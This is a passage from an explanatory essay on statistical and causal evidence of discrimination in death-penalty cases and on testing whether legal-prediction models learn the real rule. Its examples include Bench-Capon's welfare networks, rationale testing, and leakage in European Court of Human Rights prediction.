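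The trial judge also complained that the study predicted sentences badly. According to a footnote in the opinion, the largest model had an r² between 0.46 and 0.48, which means it accounted for 46 to 48 per cent of the variation in sentences. The judge mistakenly took this to mean that the model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. Since only about one defendant in 20 received a death sentence, a program that never predicted one would be right about 95 per cent of the time, yet its r² would be zero.

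### From an effect to one man's sentence

Suppose the effect was real. Imagine 1,000 defendants in the middle range, all with white victims, of whom 340 receive death sentences. If their victims had been black, 140 would have. Suppose also that having a white victim never helps a defendant. The defendants then divide as follows:

| Sentence if the victim is white | Sentence if the victim is black | Defendants |
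|---|---|---|
| Death | Death | 140 |
| Death | Prison | 200 |
| Prison | Prison | 660 |

The victim's race makes no difference to 800 of the 1,000 sentences, but it decides 200 of the 340 death sentences. That is 59 per cent, or "almost six in ten", as Brennan put it. He had in effect calculated the probability of necessity that the family needed in the drug case, with the same formula the courts use in their doubling-of-risk rule.

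As in the drug case, the formula gives a lower limit if the comparison is fair. The true share would be above 59 per cent if having a white victim helped some defendants. So if Baldus's comparison was fair, a defendant from this group would more likely than not have avoided a death sentence had his victim been black.

But nobody could tell whether McCleskey was one of the 200 or one of the 140. The probability also depends on which group we assign him to. If juries sentenced 90 per cent of the worst killers of white people to death and 80 per cent of the worst killers of black people, race would decide only one in nine of the white-victim death sentences. McCleskey's jury found that he had killed an on-duty police officer during an armed robbery. A comparison limited to killers of police officers might have produced a different figure, but from far fewer cases.

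The example also shows why r² is a poor guide to how much race matters. If half of all victims were white and half black, and the death-sentence rates were 34 and 14 per cent respectively, the victim's race alone would have an r² of about 0.05. Race would be a weak predictor of sentences even though it decided most of the death sentences in white-victim cases.

Even proof that race had decided McCleskey's sentence would not have shown who discriminated. Prosecutors sought the death penalty far more often when the victim was white, so the effect of race could have come from them, from jurors or from both. To find an equal protection violation, the majority required proof that someone who decided his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

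### Which differences count as discrimination

Some of the features a researcher controls for may depend on the victim's race. For example, police might assign more detectives when the victim is white and so collect stronger evidence. Comparing only cases with equally strong evidence would then leave out this part of race's effect. Whether to leave it out depends on what we mean by discrimination.

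*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes how to use a causal diagram to split a disparity into three parts. The *direct* part follows an arrow from race to the decision. The *indirect* part goes through a *mediator*, something that race affects and that in turn affects the decision, such as the strength of the evidence. The *spurious* part comes from a common cause of race and the decision, so it is not an effect of race.

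In an invented state, every murder defendant starts with a 4 per cent chance of a death sentence. A white victim adds 6 percentage points, strong evidence adds 20, and a trial in a harsh county adds 10. Police find strong evidence in 70 per cent of white-victim cases and 30 per cent of black-victim cases. Because of where people live, 60 per cent of white-victim cases and 20 per cent of black-victim cases come from harsh counties.

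| Source of the death-sentence rate | White victim | Black victim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Victim's race (direct) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Strength of evidence (indirect) | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| County (spurious) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Total, per cent | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The total effect of race is

P(death|do(white victim)) − P(death|do(black victim))

which is 14 points here, because an intervention on race leaves the county as it was. To isolate the direct part, we imagine a white victim in a case with the evidence that police would have collected for a black one:

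direct effect = P(death with a white victim and the evidence for a black victim) − P(death|do(black victim))

If half of all victims are white, this is 20 − 14 = 6 points. For the indirect part, we keep the victim black but imagine the evidence that police would have collected for a white victim, which gives 22 − 14 = 8 points. The two parts add up to the total effect because each factor adds a fixed amount. They would not add up if strong evidence mattered more when the victim was white.

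People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about how much discrimination there is. Someone who thinks strong evidence is a proper reason for a harsher sentence will count 6 points as discrimination. Someone who objects to the police neglecting black victims will count 14. A third may hold the state responsible for letting its counties apply one law so differently, and count all 18.

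Binkyte and colleagues call a mediator an "explaining variable" if it justifies a difference and a "proxy" if it doesn't. In their hiring example, an applicant's political beliefs can influence both her record of community service and her home address, but an employer may rely only on her record of service. They suggest that experts could classify the mediators. Experts may know how an employer uses addresses, but whether the employer ought to use them is a moral or legal question. The Supreme Court settled such a question in *McCleskey* when it included the strength of the evidence and the capability of the local police among the legitimate influences on a sentence.

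The same problem arises in university admissions. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men and 34 per cent of the women who applied for graduate study, although men and women were admitted at about the same rate within each department. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that admitted a smaller share of their applicants. Whether the gap was fair depends on whether the applicants' choice of department justifies it.

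### "The same person with a different race"

All these calculations assume that we can change race in a model and leave other things as they were. In defending this way of thinking about discrimination, Pearl quoted an American court's test for employment cases (Phenomenal World 2019). The test was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

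The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that this model of discrimination is wrong. Most earlier critics had objected that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Her more basic objection is that a person's race in American society is bound up with where his family could live, which schools he attended and how the police treat him. If we hold all of this fixed, we change little more than the colour of his skin. But if we let it change, we are comparing two people with very different lives, so everything else is no longer the same.

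Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. She argues that to recognise discrimination we need an account of the social practices that constitute racial categories and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories. An estimate of the effect of race cannot replace either.

One reply is to change only what the decision-maker believes about someone's race. In paired-résumé experiments, researchers send employers similar applications under different names. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names received about 50 per cent more calls than those with typically black names. Researchers could similarly give mock jurors the same case file, with a photograph of a white victim for some and a black victim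 for others.

This works well for a single decision on a fixed file, although a name can also suggest a person's social class. But the mock jurors' file would contain whatever evidence the police had collected, so the experiment would miss any effect of race on the investigation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most researchers on causal inference now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate that effect with discriminatory treatment. If the two differ, a study that finds no effect of perceived race could wrongly discredit a claim of discrimination in court.

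Another reply is to let the mediators change along with race and then select the paths that count, as in the invented state. Researchers call this approach *causal fairness analysis*. A critique in Phenomenal World objects that it still switches race on and off at the top of a diagram and then keeps the effects along paths that someone has "deemed fair". The approach makes that choice visible, but someone must still make it and must also know the diagram.

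*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) responds to the objection by treating race as a summary of more detailed features. The modeller must state which features make up race and which are its effects. Changing a person's race then means changing the features that make it up, so "a different race" has a definite meaning within the model. Two people who disagree about whether neighbourhood is part of race will build different models, and may reach different verdicts about the same employer.

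### What the law now accepts as proof

Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. Justice Powell later said that his vote in McCleskey's case was the one he most wished he had cast differently, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*.

Federal courts still look for discrimination in particular decisions. In 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Terry Pitchford, a black prisoner in Mississippi whose prosecutor had removed four of the five black people in the final jury pool. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi man on death row*, the majority thought his lawyers had been denied a proper chance to challenge those removals. In such a challenge a court can ask one prosecutor for his reasons, but Powell thought it impossible to ask the hundreds of juries in Georgia for theirs.

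Some states have allowed challenges like McCleskey's. Washington's highest court accepted similar statistical arguments under the state constitution and found that the state had imposed the death penalty "in an arbitrary and racially biased manner", Law360 reported. According to INDY Week's *N.C. Supreme Court Says Racial Justice Act Repeal Can’t Be Retroactive*, North Carolina's 2009 Racial Justice Act let prisoners show that race was a significant factor in death sentences, for example because prosecutors sought them more often in cases with victims of one race. The legislature repealed the act in 2013, but prisoners who had already filed claims could still pursue them.

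One of them was Hasson Bacote, whose case a judge decided in 2025. TRT World's *Judge finds racial bias in death penalty case in North Carolina* describes a ruling that combined statistics with evidence about individual decisions. In Johnston County, every black defendant in a capital case had received a death sentence, compared with 45 per cent of similar white defendants. Bacote's prosecutor had removed 75 per cent of the potential black jurors and 23 per cent of the others. The prosecutor said he removed five black jurors because they had doubts about the death penalty, but he kept white jurors who expressed similar doubts, some in nearly identical words. The judge found racial bias in Bacote's case and in the county, but did not find it proved for the whole state.

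California passed its own Racial Justice Act in 2020. Defendants can establish a violation by showing that someone in their case displayed racial bias, or that the authorities treated similarly situated people of different races differently. Applying the second test requires deciding which paths count. The lawyer David Ettinger (2026) notes that the test appears to compare defendants only within the same county, which would exclude the 4 points due to county in the invented state. An analysis of a 2026 bill to amend the act, published by the California Legislature, defines "race-neutral factors" in sentencing to exclude any influenced by systemic or institutional bias. Under that definition, the 8 points due to evidence would count as discrimination if biased policing had produced them.

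Statistics can also help a defendant get more evidence. In *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern* (2026), an appeal court held that the defence was entitled to records about plea deals because of county figures showing that prosecutors were more likely to charge Latino people than white people with murder, along with similar figures. In June 2026 the California Supreme Court made its first rulings on the state's Racial Justice Act and overturned a death sentence because a prosecutor had compared a black defendant to a "Bengal tiger". California Courts' *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026) reports that two justices complained that the court had otherwise narrowed the law.

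A separate lawsuit challenges California's entire death penalty. The state public defender and civil rights groups filed it in 2024 with 14 studies of sentencing. Attorney General Rob Bonta hired the Princeton economist Crystal Yang to examine these and eight others. According to Infobae's *El fiscal general de California considera inconstitucional la pena de muerte* (2026), more than two thirds of the studies found that a death sentence was more likely when the victim was white, with estimated odds between two and almost nine times as high.

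On 3 December 2026 Bonta told a court in Sacramento that he would not defend the death penalty. Law360's *Calif. AG Says State's Death Penalty System Unconstitutional* reports that he maintained the equal protection claim fails under existing precedent. But he accepted the claim under the state's ban on cruel or unusual punishment. CalMatters' *Bonta says California’s death penalty is unconstitutional, won’t defend it* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a significant risk of such bias should suffice" even without clear proof. That view is close to Brennan's position in 1987. The district attorneys of Riverside and San Bernardino counties oppose the lawsuit, and the Sacramento court has not yet ruled.

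## A welfare-benefit network that gets verdicts right without learning the rule

No one could check whether Baldus's model had found the rule Georgia's juries followed, because no one knew what the rule was, or whether there was one. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing the rule himself. He wrote the conditions for a fictional welfare benefit, used them to generate thousands of decided claims, and trained neural networks on the decisions. He could then compare what the networks had learned with the actual rule.

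Lawyers call a concept open-textured if its boundaries are not settled in advance, as with "reasonable care". Neural networks seemed promising for such concepts because they could learn from decided cases alone, without anyone analysing the concept first. Bench-Capon's conditions for the benefit have sharp boundaries, so it looks open-textured only to someone who doesn't know the conditions. He reported broadly the same results when he blurred the boundaries.

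### The benefit and the networks

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
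6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve facts about a claimant are enough to apply the rule, but Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to each claim to see whether they would confuse the networks. He expected the conditions on age and distance to be the hardest to learn, because in each the effect of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only for people between 60 and 65, and a long journey counts against the wife of an in-patient but in favour of the wife of an out-patient.

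A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is close to the recorded decision, here 1 for an eligible claimant and 0 for an ineligible one. Bench-Capon built networks with one, two and three hidden layers between input and output, and trained them on 2,400 claims, half of them from eligible claimants. For each condition of eligibility, he designed 200 of the 1,200 ineligible claims to fail it and filled in their other facts at random.

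On 2,000 new claims generated in the same way, the networks were right in 98.75 to 99.25 per cent of cases. Bench-Capon then varied the age, from 0 to 100, of claimants who met every other condition. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have awarded the pensioners' benefit even to infants. The network with three hidden layers took some account of age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and put the pension ages of men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate on ordinary claims. None of the networks had learned the distance condition at all.

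### How four conditions give 99 per cent accuracy

Ignoring two conditions had cost the networks very little, because most of the refused claims failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon assumed that a condition filled in at random fails half the time. A network that knows only the marriage condition then catches the 200 claims designed to fail it and half of the other 1,000. Each further condition catches the 200 claims designed for it and half of whatever is left:

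| Conditions known | Refused claims caught, out of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One | 700 | 79.2 per cent |
| Two | 1,000 | 91.7 per cent |
| Three | 1,125 | 96.9 per cent |
| Four | 1,175 | 98.95 per cent |

To test this explanation, he generated new claims in which every refused claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent.

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software. They generated new data and trained new networks 50 times, then averaged the results. Accuracy was again about 99 per cent on ordinary claims, and 71 to 73 per cent on claims that failed one condition. On two tests that each isolated a single condition, accuracy was 50 to 53 per cent for age and 50 per cent for distance. A program that approved everybody would score 42.5 per cent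 on the age test and 50 per cent on the distance test. The networks had therefore learned very little about age and nothing about distance.

The networks must have missed parts of other conditions too. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would approve every eligible claimant and refuse four sixths of the ineligible ones, scoring 83 per cent on the one-failure test. The networks scored 72 per cent, which means they refused fewer than half of the ineligible claimants.

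The ranges from which Steging and colleagues drew their random values explain why. A claimant with random facts has a 0.19 chance of having paid enough contributions, a 0.5 chance of being married to the patient, a 0.5 chance of being in the country, a 0.3 chance of having little enough capital and a 0.5 chance of living at the right distance. The chance of meeting all five is about 0.007, so of the 200 claims designed to fail on age, only one or two fail on age alone. Every other claimant who was too young also failed another condition that would explain the refusal. About one claim in the whole training set fails on distance alone.

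In the learner-driver example, every vehicle on the road was insured, so more road cases could not show whether insurance mattered. Ordinary welfare claims do include some that fail on age or distance alone, but these are very rare, so more data should help, though slowly. When Steging and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 ordinary claims, including about 50 such claims, accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent on ordinary claims but to only 60 to 67 per cent on the age and distance tests.

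### Training on claims that fail one condition

To improve the networks, Bench-Capon trained them on a new set of the same size, in which each refused claim failed exactly one condition. The networks with one and two hidden layers then scored about 98 per cent on claims of that kind and still about 99 per cent on ordinary ones. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent. The improved networks had learned the five-year gap between men's and women's pension ages, but put both ages 15 years too low, at 45 and 50.

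The replication found a similar improvement. The table gives percentages of correct answers. Ranges cover all three network designs, and single figures in the last two rows come from one design:

| Training claims | Ordinary claims | Claims failing one condition | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99 | 71–73 | 50–53 | 50 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81–83 | 60–65 | 64–67 |
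| 2,400 failing one condition | 96 | 91 | 86 | 86 |
| 50,000 failing one condition | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97 |

Training on 2,400 redesigned claims taught the networks much more of the rule but lowered their accuracy on ordinary claims from 99 to 96 per cent. A benefits office that compared networks only on ordinary claims would have chosen one that ignored distance. With 50,000 redesigned claims, the networks also learned the correct pension ages, 60 and 65.

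Networks of this size can represent the two difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant numbers, the networks learned both almost perfectly, even from ordinary claims.

But as Bench-Capon himself concluded, only someone who already knows the rule can design the better training set. To construct a claimant who fails on age alone, the designer has to know the other five conditions and make sure that she meets them. Someone who did not know the conditions could not tell which kind of training set he had, even if the network was highly accurate, because both kinds produced high accuracy.

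Real claims might resemble the better set. Bench-Capon suggested that people tend to apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so those who are refused may narrowly fail just one or two conditions. He did not think the argument conclusive, because it depends on claimants understanding the conditions. He also cautioned that his experiment proved little in general, because the result depended on how failures were distributed in the data and perhaps on the type of network.

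### Looking inside the network

Even if accuracy cannot reveal a missing condition, examining the network might. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, with the decision as input and the facts as output, to see which facts were associated with eligibility. Marriage, absence, contributions and capital stood out, but two of the irrelevant numbers ranked above sex. Distance and type of patient hardly registered, because either can take any value in a successful claim as long as the combination is right.

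Researchers now have better tools for this, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a program's output. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both to networks of this kind. The tools showed which features affected the decisions, but even a highly accurate network that used the relevant features could have an unsound rationale. For example, a network may rely heavily on age and still put the pension age at 45.

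Other learning methods have got different parts of the rule wrong. *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, which describes the benefit data for other researchers, reviews several. HeRo, a program that looks for rules with exceptions, produced an accurate set of rules that left out contributions. A method that lets an expert explain the program's mistakes did better. After the expert explained six misclassified claims, the program's rules were almost entirely correct, with a slight error in the distance limit.

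The legal scholar Dan Hunter objected in 1999 that Bench-Capon's experiment was not really about law, because the networks could at best reproduce a rule that somebody had already written down. Bart Verheij, who co-wrote the replication, replied in a 2012 commentary that Hunter had missed the point that the patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules that led to them. He agreed that the networks could not adapt to new circumstances, take account of landmark precedents or weigh values. Real law is harder to learn in all these respects, so the experiment, if anything, made the networks' task too easy.

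### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also tried a real rule, from articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code. Under this rule, a person must repair damage he caused by an unlawful act if the act is *imputable* to him and the law he broke was meant to prevent that kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from his fault, or from something for which he is answerable by law or common opinion.

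The researchers reduced the rule to ten yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 1,024 ways. The person has to pay in 112 of these. Networks trained on the full range of cases scored 100 per cent or very nearly, including on tests of single conditions. The researchers pointed out that anyone with every possible case could look up the answer.

The researchers then trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the possible ones. The networks still scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary test cases. To check whether the networks had learned the imputability condition, the researchers used the 128 cases that met every other condition. When the act was not imputable, the output should have been 0, but the network with three hidden layers averaged 0.875, so it would have made most of these people pay for harm not imputable to them.

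Only 16 of the 128 cases involve an act that is not imputable, and all 16 are variations on one situation, in which none of the three grounds for imputing the act is present. The researchers concluded from the mean output that the network got 87.5 per cent of these cases wrong. But its overall test accuracy of 91 per cent implies about 11 errors in the 16, or a little under 70 per cent. Either way, the network had largely missed the imputability condition.

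Imputability alone decides the outcome in only those 16 of the 1,024 cases, which also explains how the network could miss it. A program that never considered imputability would be right about the other 1,008, or 98.4 per cent. By the same proportions, a person would have escaped liability for this reason alone in only about four of the 500 training cases.

### Testing a program against a known rule

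Steging and colleagues turned these experiments into a general method for testing a program's rationale:

1. Measure the program's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to design test cases in which a single element of the rule decides the outcome.
3. Compare the program's answers on those cases with the correct ones.

They compare this to unit testing, in which developers check each component of a program separately. The method works with any kind of program because the tester needs only the program's answers. It is also a causal experiment, like the one in which researchers edited single digits in pictures. By changing only a claimant's age, the tester finds out whether age affects the program's decision.

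The second step requires an expert who knows the rule. If the expert overlooks a condition, nobody will test for it, and the program may pass every test without having learned that condition. The method is also harder to apply where lawyers disagree about the rule. The judges in *Imbree v McNeilly* gave different reasons for holding the learner driver liable. A tester could use a case about an uninsured boat to distinguish those reasons, but there would be no agreed answer to mark the program against.

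Real legal data are also scarcer and messier than the cases in these experiments. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested the method under worse conditions and added a fourth step, retraining the program on cases designed to correct the faults found. They used legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The model derives a verdict from 32 yes-or-no factors grouped into five issues, and the verdict is a violation only if all five issues are satisfied. They generated artificial cases from this model because lawyers would have had to extract the factors from real judgments by hand.

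On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a network trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 on similar cases but only 93 and 95 on tests of the two most complicated issues. Training on cases in which every non-violation failed exactly one issue raised those scores to 98 and 99, and this time overall accuracy improved as well.

The advantage of the redesigned cases was largest when cases were few, as they usually are in law. It persisted when the researchers replaced some of the factors with "unknown". It also persisted when they reversed some at random, until about 30 or 40 per cent were wrong. The researchers acknowledged that the experts' model would have beaten the networks, since it had generated the correct answers. The method would be most useful where experts know parts of a rule well enough to test them but cannot write down the whole rule.

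### Language models that can read the rule

Bench-Capon's networks had to work out the rule from decisions. A large language model can instead read the rule in the question, but it may still apply it badly. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested this with puzzles about witnesses in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*. Each puzzle states that we should believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice reports that the train is late and Bob calls her a liar, we should not believe Alice. If Carol then calls Bob a liar, we should believe Alice again.

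In a single chain of this kind, we should believe the first witness if the number of witnesses is odd. A computer can generate any number of these puzzles with new names and statements, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The researchers tested seven models from 2024 on chains of up to 25 witnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77 per cent correctly, GPT-4o 72 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 54 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Most of the models did worse when the number of witnesses was even, because they tended to answer that we should believe the first witness, whatever the later witnesses said. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, solved all 75 chains it received.

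Puzzles were harder when several witnesses accused the first witness. In one example, Bob and Charlie both call Alice a liar, and Dan calls Charlie a liar. Nobody contradicts Bob, so we should not believe Alice. GPT-4o worked through the statements in order from Alice's to Dan's, left Bob's out of its final reasoning and concluded that the train was late. It got the same puzzle right when the statements came in a different order.

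Accuracy was again misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 87 per cent of these branching puzzles correctly, but the right answer to 91 per cent of them was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have done better. On 262 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had got wrong, o1-preview was right 91.6 per cent of the time, and in every mistake it accepted the testimony of a witness it should have rejected.

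Much stronger models have since replaced the ones behind these results. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems of a related kind, in which arguments rest on premises and rules and some arguments outrank others. A computer program checked the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34.5 per cent of the 1,440 problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 62.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4 per cent. The tests did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave fully correct answers to only 57.5 per cent of the problems that required identifying where the support for a claim had failed and which arguments had defeated it, although most of its answers to these problems were nearly right.

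Language models can also reach the right decision through incomplete reasoning. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the facts of a case and written rules from areas such as contracts and government regulations. They checked whether each model's written reasoning covered every condition that the decision required. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim but gives a missed deadline as the reason, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The claim should have been rejected because the policy did not cover the loss.

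The models gave incomplete or inconsistent grounds for between 25 and 77 per cent of their correct decisions. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5 27B, decided 88 per cent of cases correctly but gave such grounds for about a quarter of those decisions. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because people who reviewed a sample of the automatic labels found that they had missed about a fifth of the complete justifications. A condition may also have influenced a decision without appearing in the written reasoning. Testing this would require changing the condition to see whether the decision changes, as Bench-Capon did with the claimants' ages.

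## Predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

Steging and colleagues used artificial cases about the right to a fair trial, but other researchers have trained programs on the text of real judgments. Much of this work concerns the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court publishes its judgments online in a standard format, and for each article of the Convention it either finds a violation or does not.

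### Early results

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 cases under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life). They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time.

The input was the text of a judgment without the part that announces the result. The program measured how often each of the 2,000 most common words and short phrases appeared, and grouped phrases that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 topics. It then used a linear support vector machine, a standard classification method, to give each feature a weight and add up the results:

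score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x is the frequency of a phrase or topic, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score predicts a violation. Under Article 3, a topic about prison conditions had a large positive weight, and a topic about long prison sentences had a large negative weight. This fits the case law, since the Court does not usually treat a long sentence as inhuman in itself. The best version of the program correctly predicted 79 per cent of the cases that were not used to train it.

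A judgment's section on the circumstances of the case predicted the outcome better than its section of legal arguments (76 per cent against 62). Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for *legal realism*, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no section of legal arguments. The researchers attributed this to complaints that the Court had rejected as inadmissible, which they counted as non-violations. That cannot explain all 360, because the data contained only 292 non-violations. With so much text missing, the comparison is poor evidence about how judges reason.

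### Facts written after the decision

The Court writes its account of the facts as part of the judgment, and Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that it might word the facts to fit the outcome. They thought the risk was limited because the Court usually relies on the findings of national courts, has to appear impartial, and produces summaries that the parties seldom dispute. They would have preferred to use the original applications but had no access to them.

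*Data leakage* occurs when the input contains information about the answer that would not be available in real use. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report an obvious example in the 2016 data, where the input still included some of the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome. In 2021 they also tested for less obvious leakage.

The Court sends some applications to the accused government for a reply, often years before it gives judgment. It attaches a document that summarizes the applicant's account and lists questions. Medvedeva and colleagues matched these documents to the later judgments and trained the same programs on the same cases twice, once with the facts from the judgment and once with the earlier document. The test cases were always more recent than the training cases.

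They measured success with the *F-score*, which combines *precision* (the share of a program's "violation" answers that are correct) with *recall* (the share of actual violations that it finds):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated the same figure for "no violation" and averaged the two. A perfect program scores 1. These are the results for H-BERT, a neural network designed for long documents:

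| Year of judgment | Facts from the judgment | Document from before the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

For 2019, the best of the three programs forecast 67 per cent of outcomes correctly from the early documents. Always answering "violation" would have been right 58 per cent of the time. For 2020, the best forecasts were right 65 per cent of the time, and always answering "violation" would have been right 67 per cent of the time.

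Leakage may not account for the entire gap between the two columns. Some of the lost accuracy could come from missing evidence, because the early document gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also covers the government's reply and anything the Court found out later. Text length does not seem to matter, because one of the programs did about as well when the researchers trimmed the judgments to the length of the early documents. Medvedeva and colleagues concluded that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts, but their experiment cannot separate this from the effect of new evidence. Either way, the right-hand column is the relevant one for an applicant who wants to know her chances.

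A program that had scored 0.92 on one year's judgments did little better than chance on the next year's. The researchers could not explain this drop, which came in 2020. They checked the length and vocabulary of the judgments, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, and found nothing unusual.

Other forecasts from information available in advance have been slightly more accurate. In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues describe a public website that forecasts the outcomes of pending Strasbourg cases with about 70 per cent accuracy. Researchers have predicted US Supreme Court decisions with similar accuracy.

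### "Represented"

Some of the models' accuracy on published judgments came from details with no legal meaning. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined a widely used dataset of about 11,000 of the Court's cases. The Court had rejected about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases as inadmissible, on formal grounds such as a missed deadline, and the dataset labelled these cases "no violation".

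In nearly all of these inadmissible cases, the section on the facts opens with standard wording that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases the Court puts this information in a separate, earlier section, which the dataset left out. The word "represented" was therefore a reliable sign of an inadmissible case. Low paragraph numbers were also a reliable sign, because inadmissible cases have no numbered section before the facts.

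The networks learned to use both signs. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, the networks' prediction flipped. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the F-score of a network trained with the numbers fell from 0.81 to 0.51.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, later checked the labels in the same dataset. It marked 5,263 cases "no violation", but the Court had examined the complaint and found no violation in only 1,143 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the Court had found a violation but worded its conclusion unusually.

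T.Y.S.S and colleagues tried to stop the networks from relying on such signs. They used simple decision trees to find the most predictive words, and an expert on the Court picked out the legally irrelevant ones. They then trained a network to predict outcomes, penalising it if a second network could predict from the first network's internal calculations which of these words the text contained, how long the text was or which state was accused.

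The new network's F-score was 0.82, about the same as before, although it relied on different parts of the text. The paragraphs that most affected its predictions had a 34 per cent overlap with those an expert considered relevant, compared with 30 per cent for the earlier network. Choosing paragraphs at random would give an overlap of 28 per cent.

Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the model's purpose. T.Y.S.S and colleagues tried to remove the identity of the accused state, because a court should not rule against a government based on which state it is. Medvedeva and colleagues kept it, because some states repeatedly violate particular rights, which is useful to know when forecasting.

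### Tests for legal concepts and precedents

A network that ignores irrelevant words may still not use legal reasons. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) tested this on a network that predicts, for each article of the Convention, whether the applicant did not rely on it, relied on it and won, or relied on it and lost. The network identified 78 per cent of the successful claims but only 10 per cent of the failed ones.

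Experts had already marked several hundred cases for legal concepts such as the presumption of innocence, a public hearing or the legitimate purpose of a restriction. Staliūnaitė and colleagues altered the network's internal representation of the cases rather than their text. This representation is the list of numbers into which the network converts a text before making a prediction. For each of 27 concepts, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from these numbers. They then adjusted the numbers until no classifier of that type could detect it, and predicted the outcome from the adjusted numbers.

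Erasing a concept made no statistically significant difference to the predictions, and sometimes improved them. The largest drop in any F-score was 0.26. The researchers concluded that such predictions are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the fall of 0.26 on failed claims, from 0.39 to 0.13, probably isn't a real effect. The concepts came from two separately annotated sets of cases, and the two scores seem to belong to different sets. Among the concepts from the set that matches the 0.39, the score never fell below 0.37.

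The test sets were also small, about 22 and 32 cases judging by the reported percentages, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The classifier failed to detect many of the concepts even before they were erased. The network may not have used those concepts, or there may have been too few marked cases to train a good classifier. So although the study found no sign that the network used legal concepts, it could easily have missed one.

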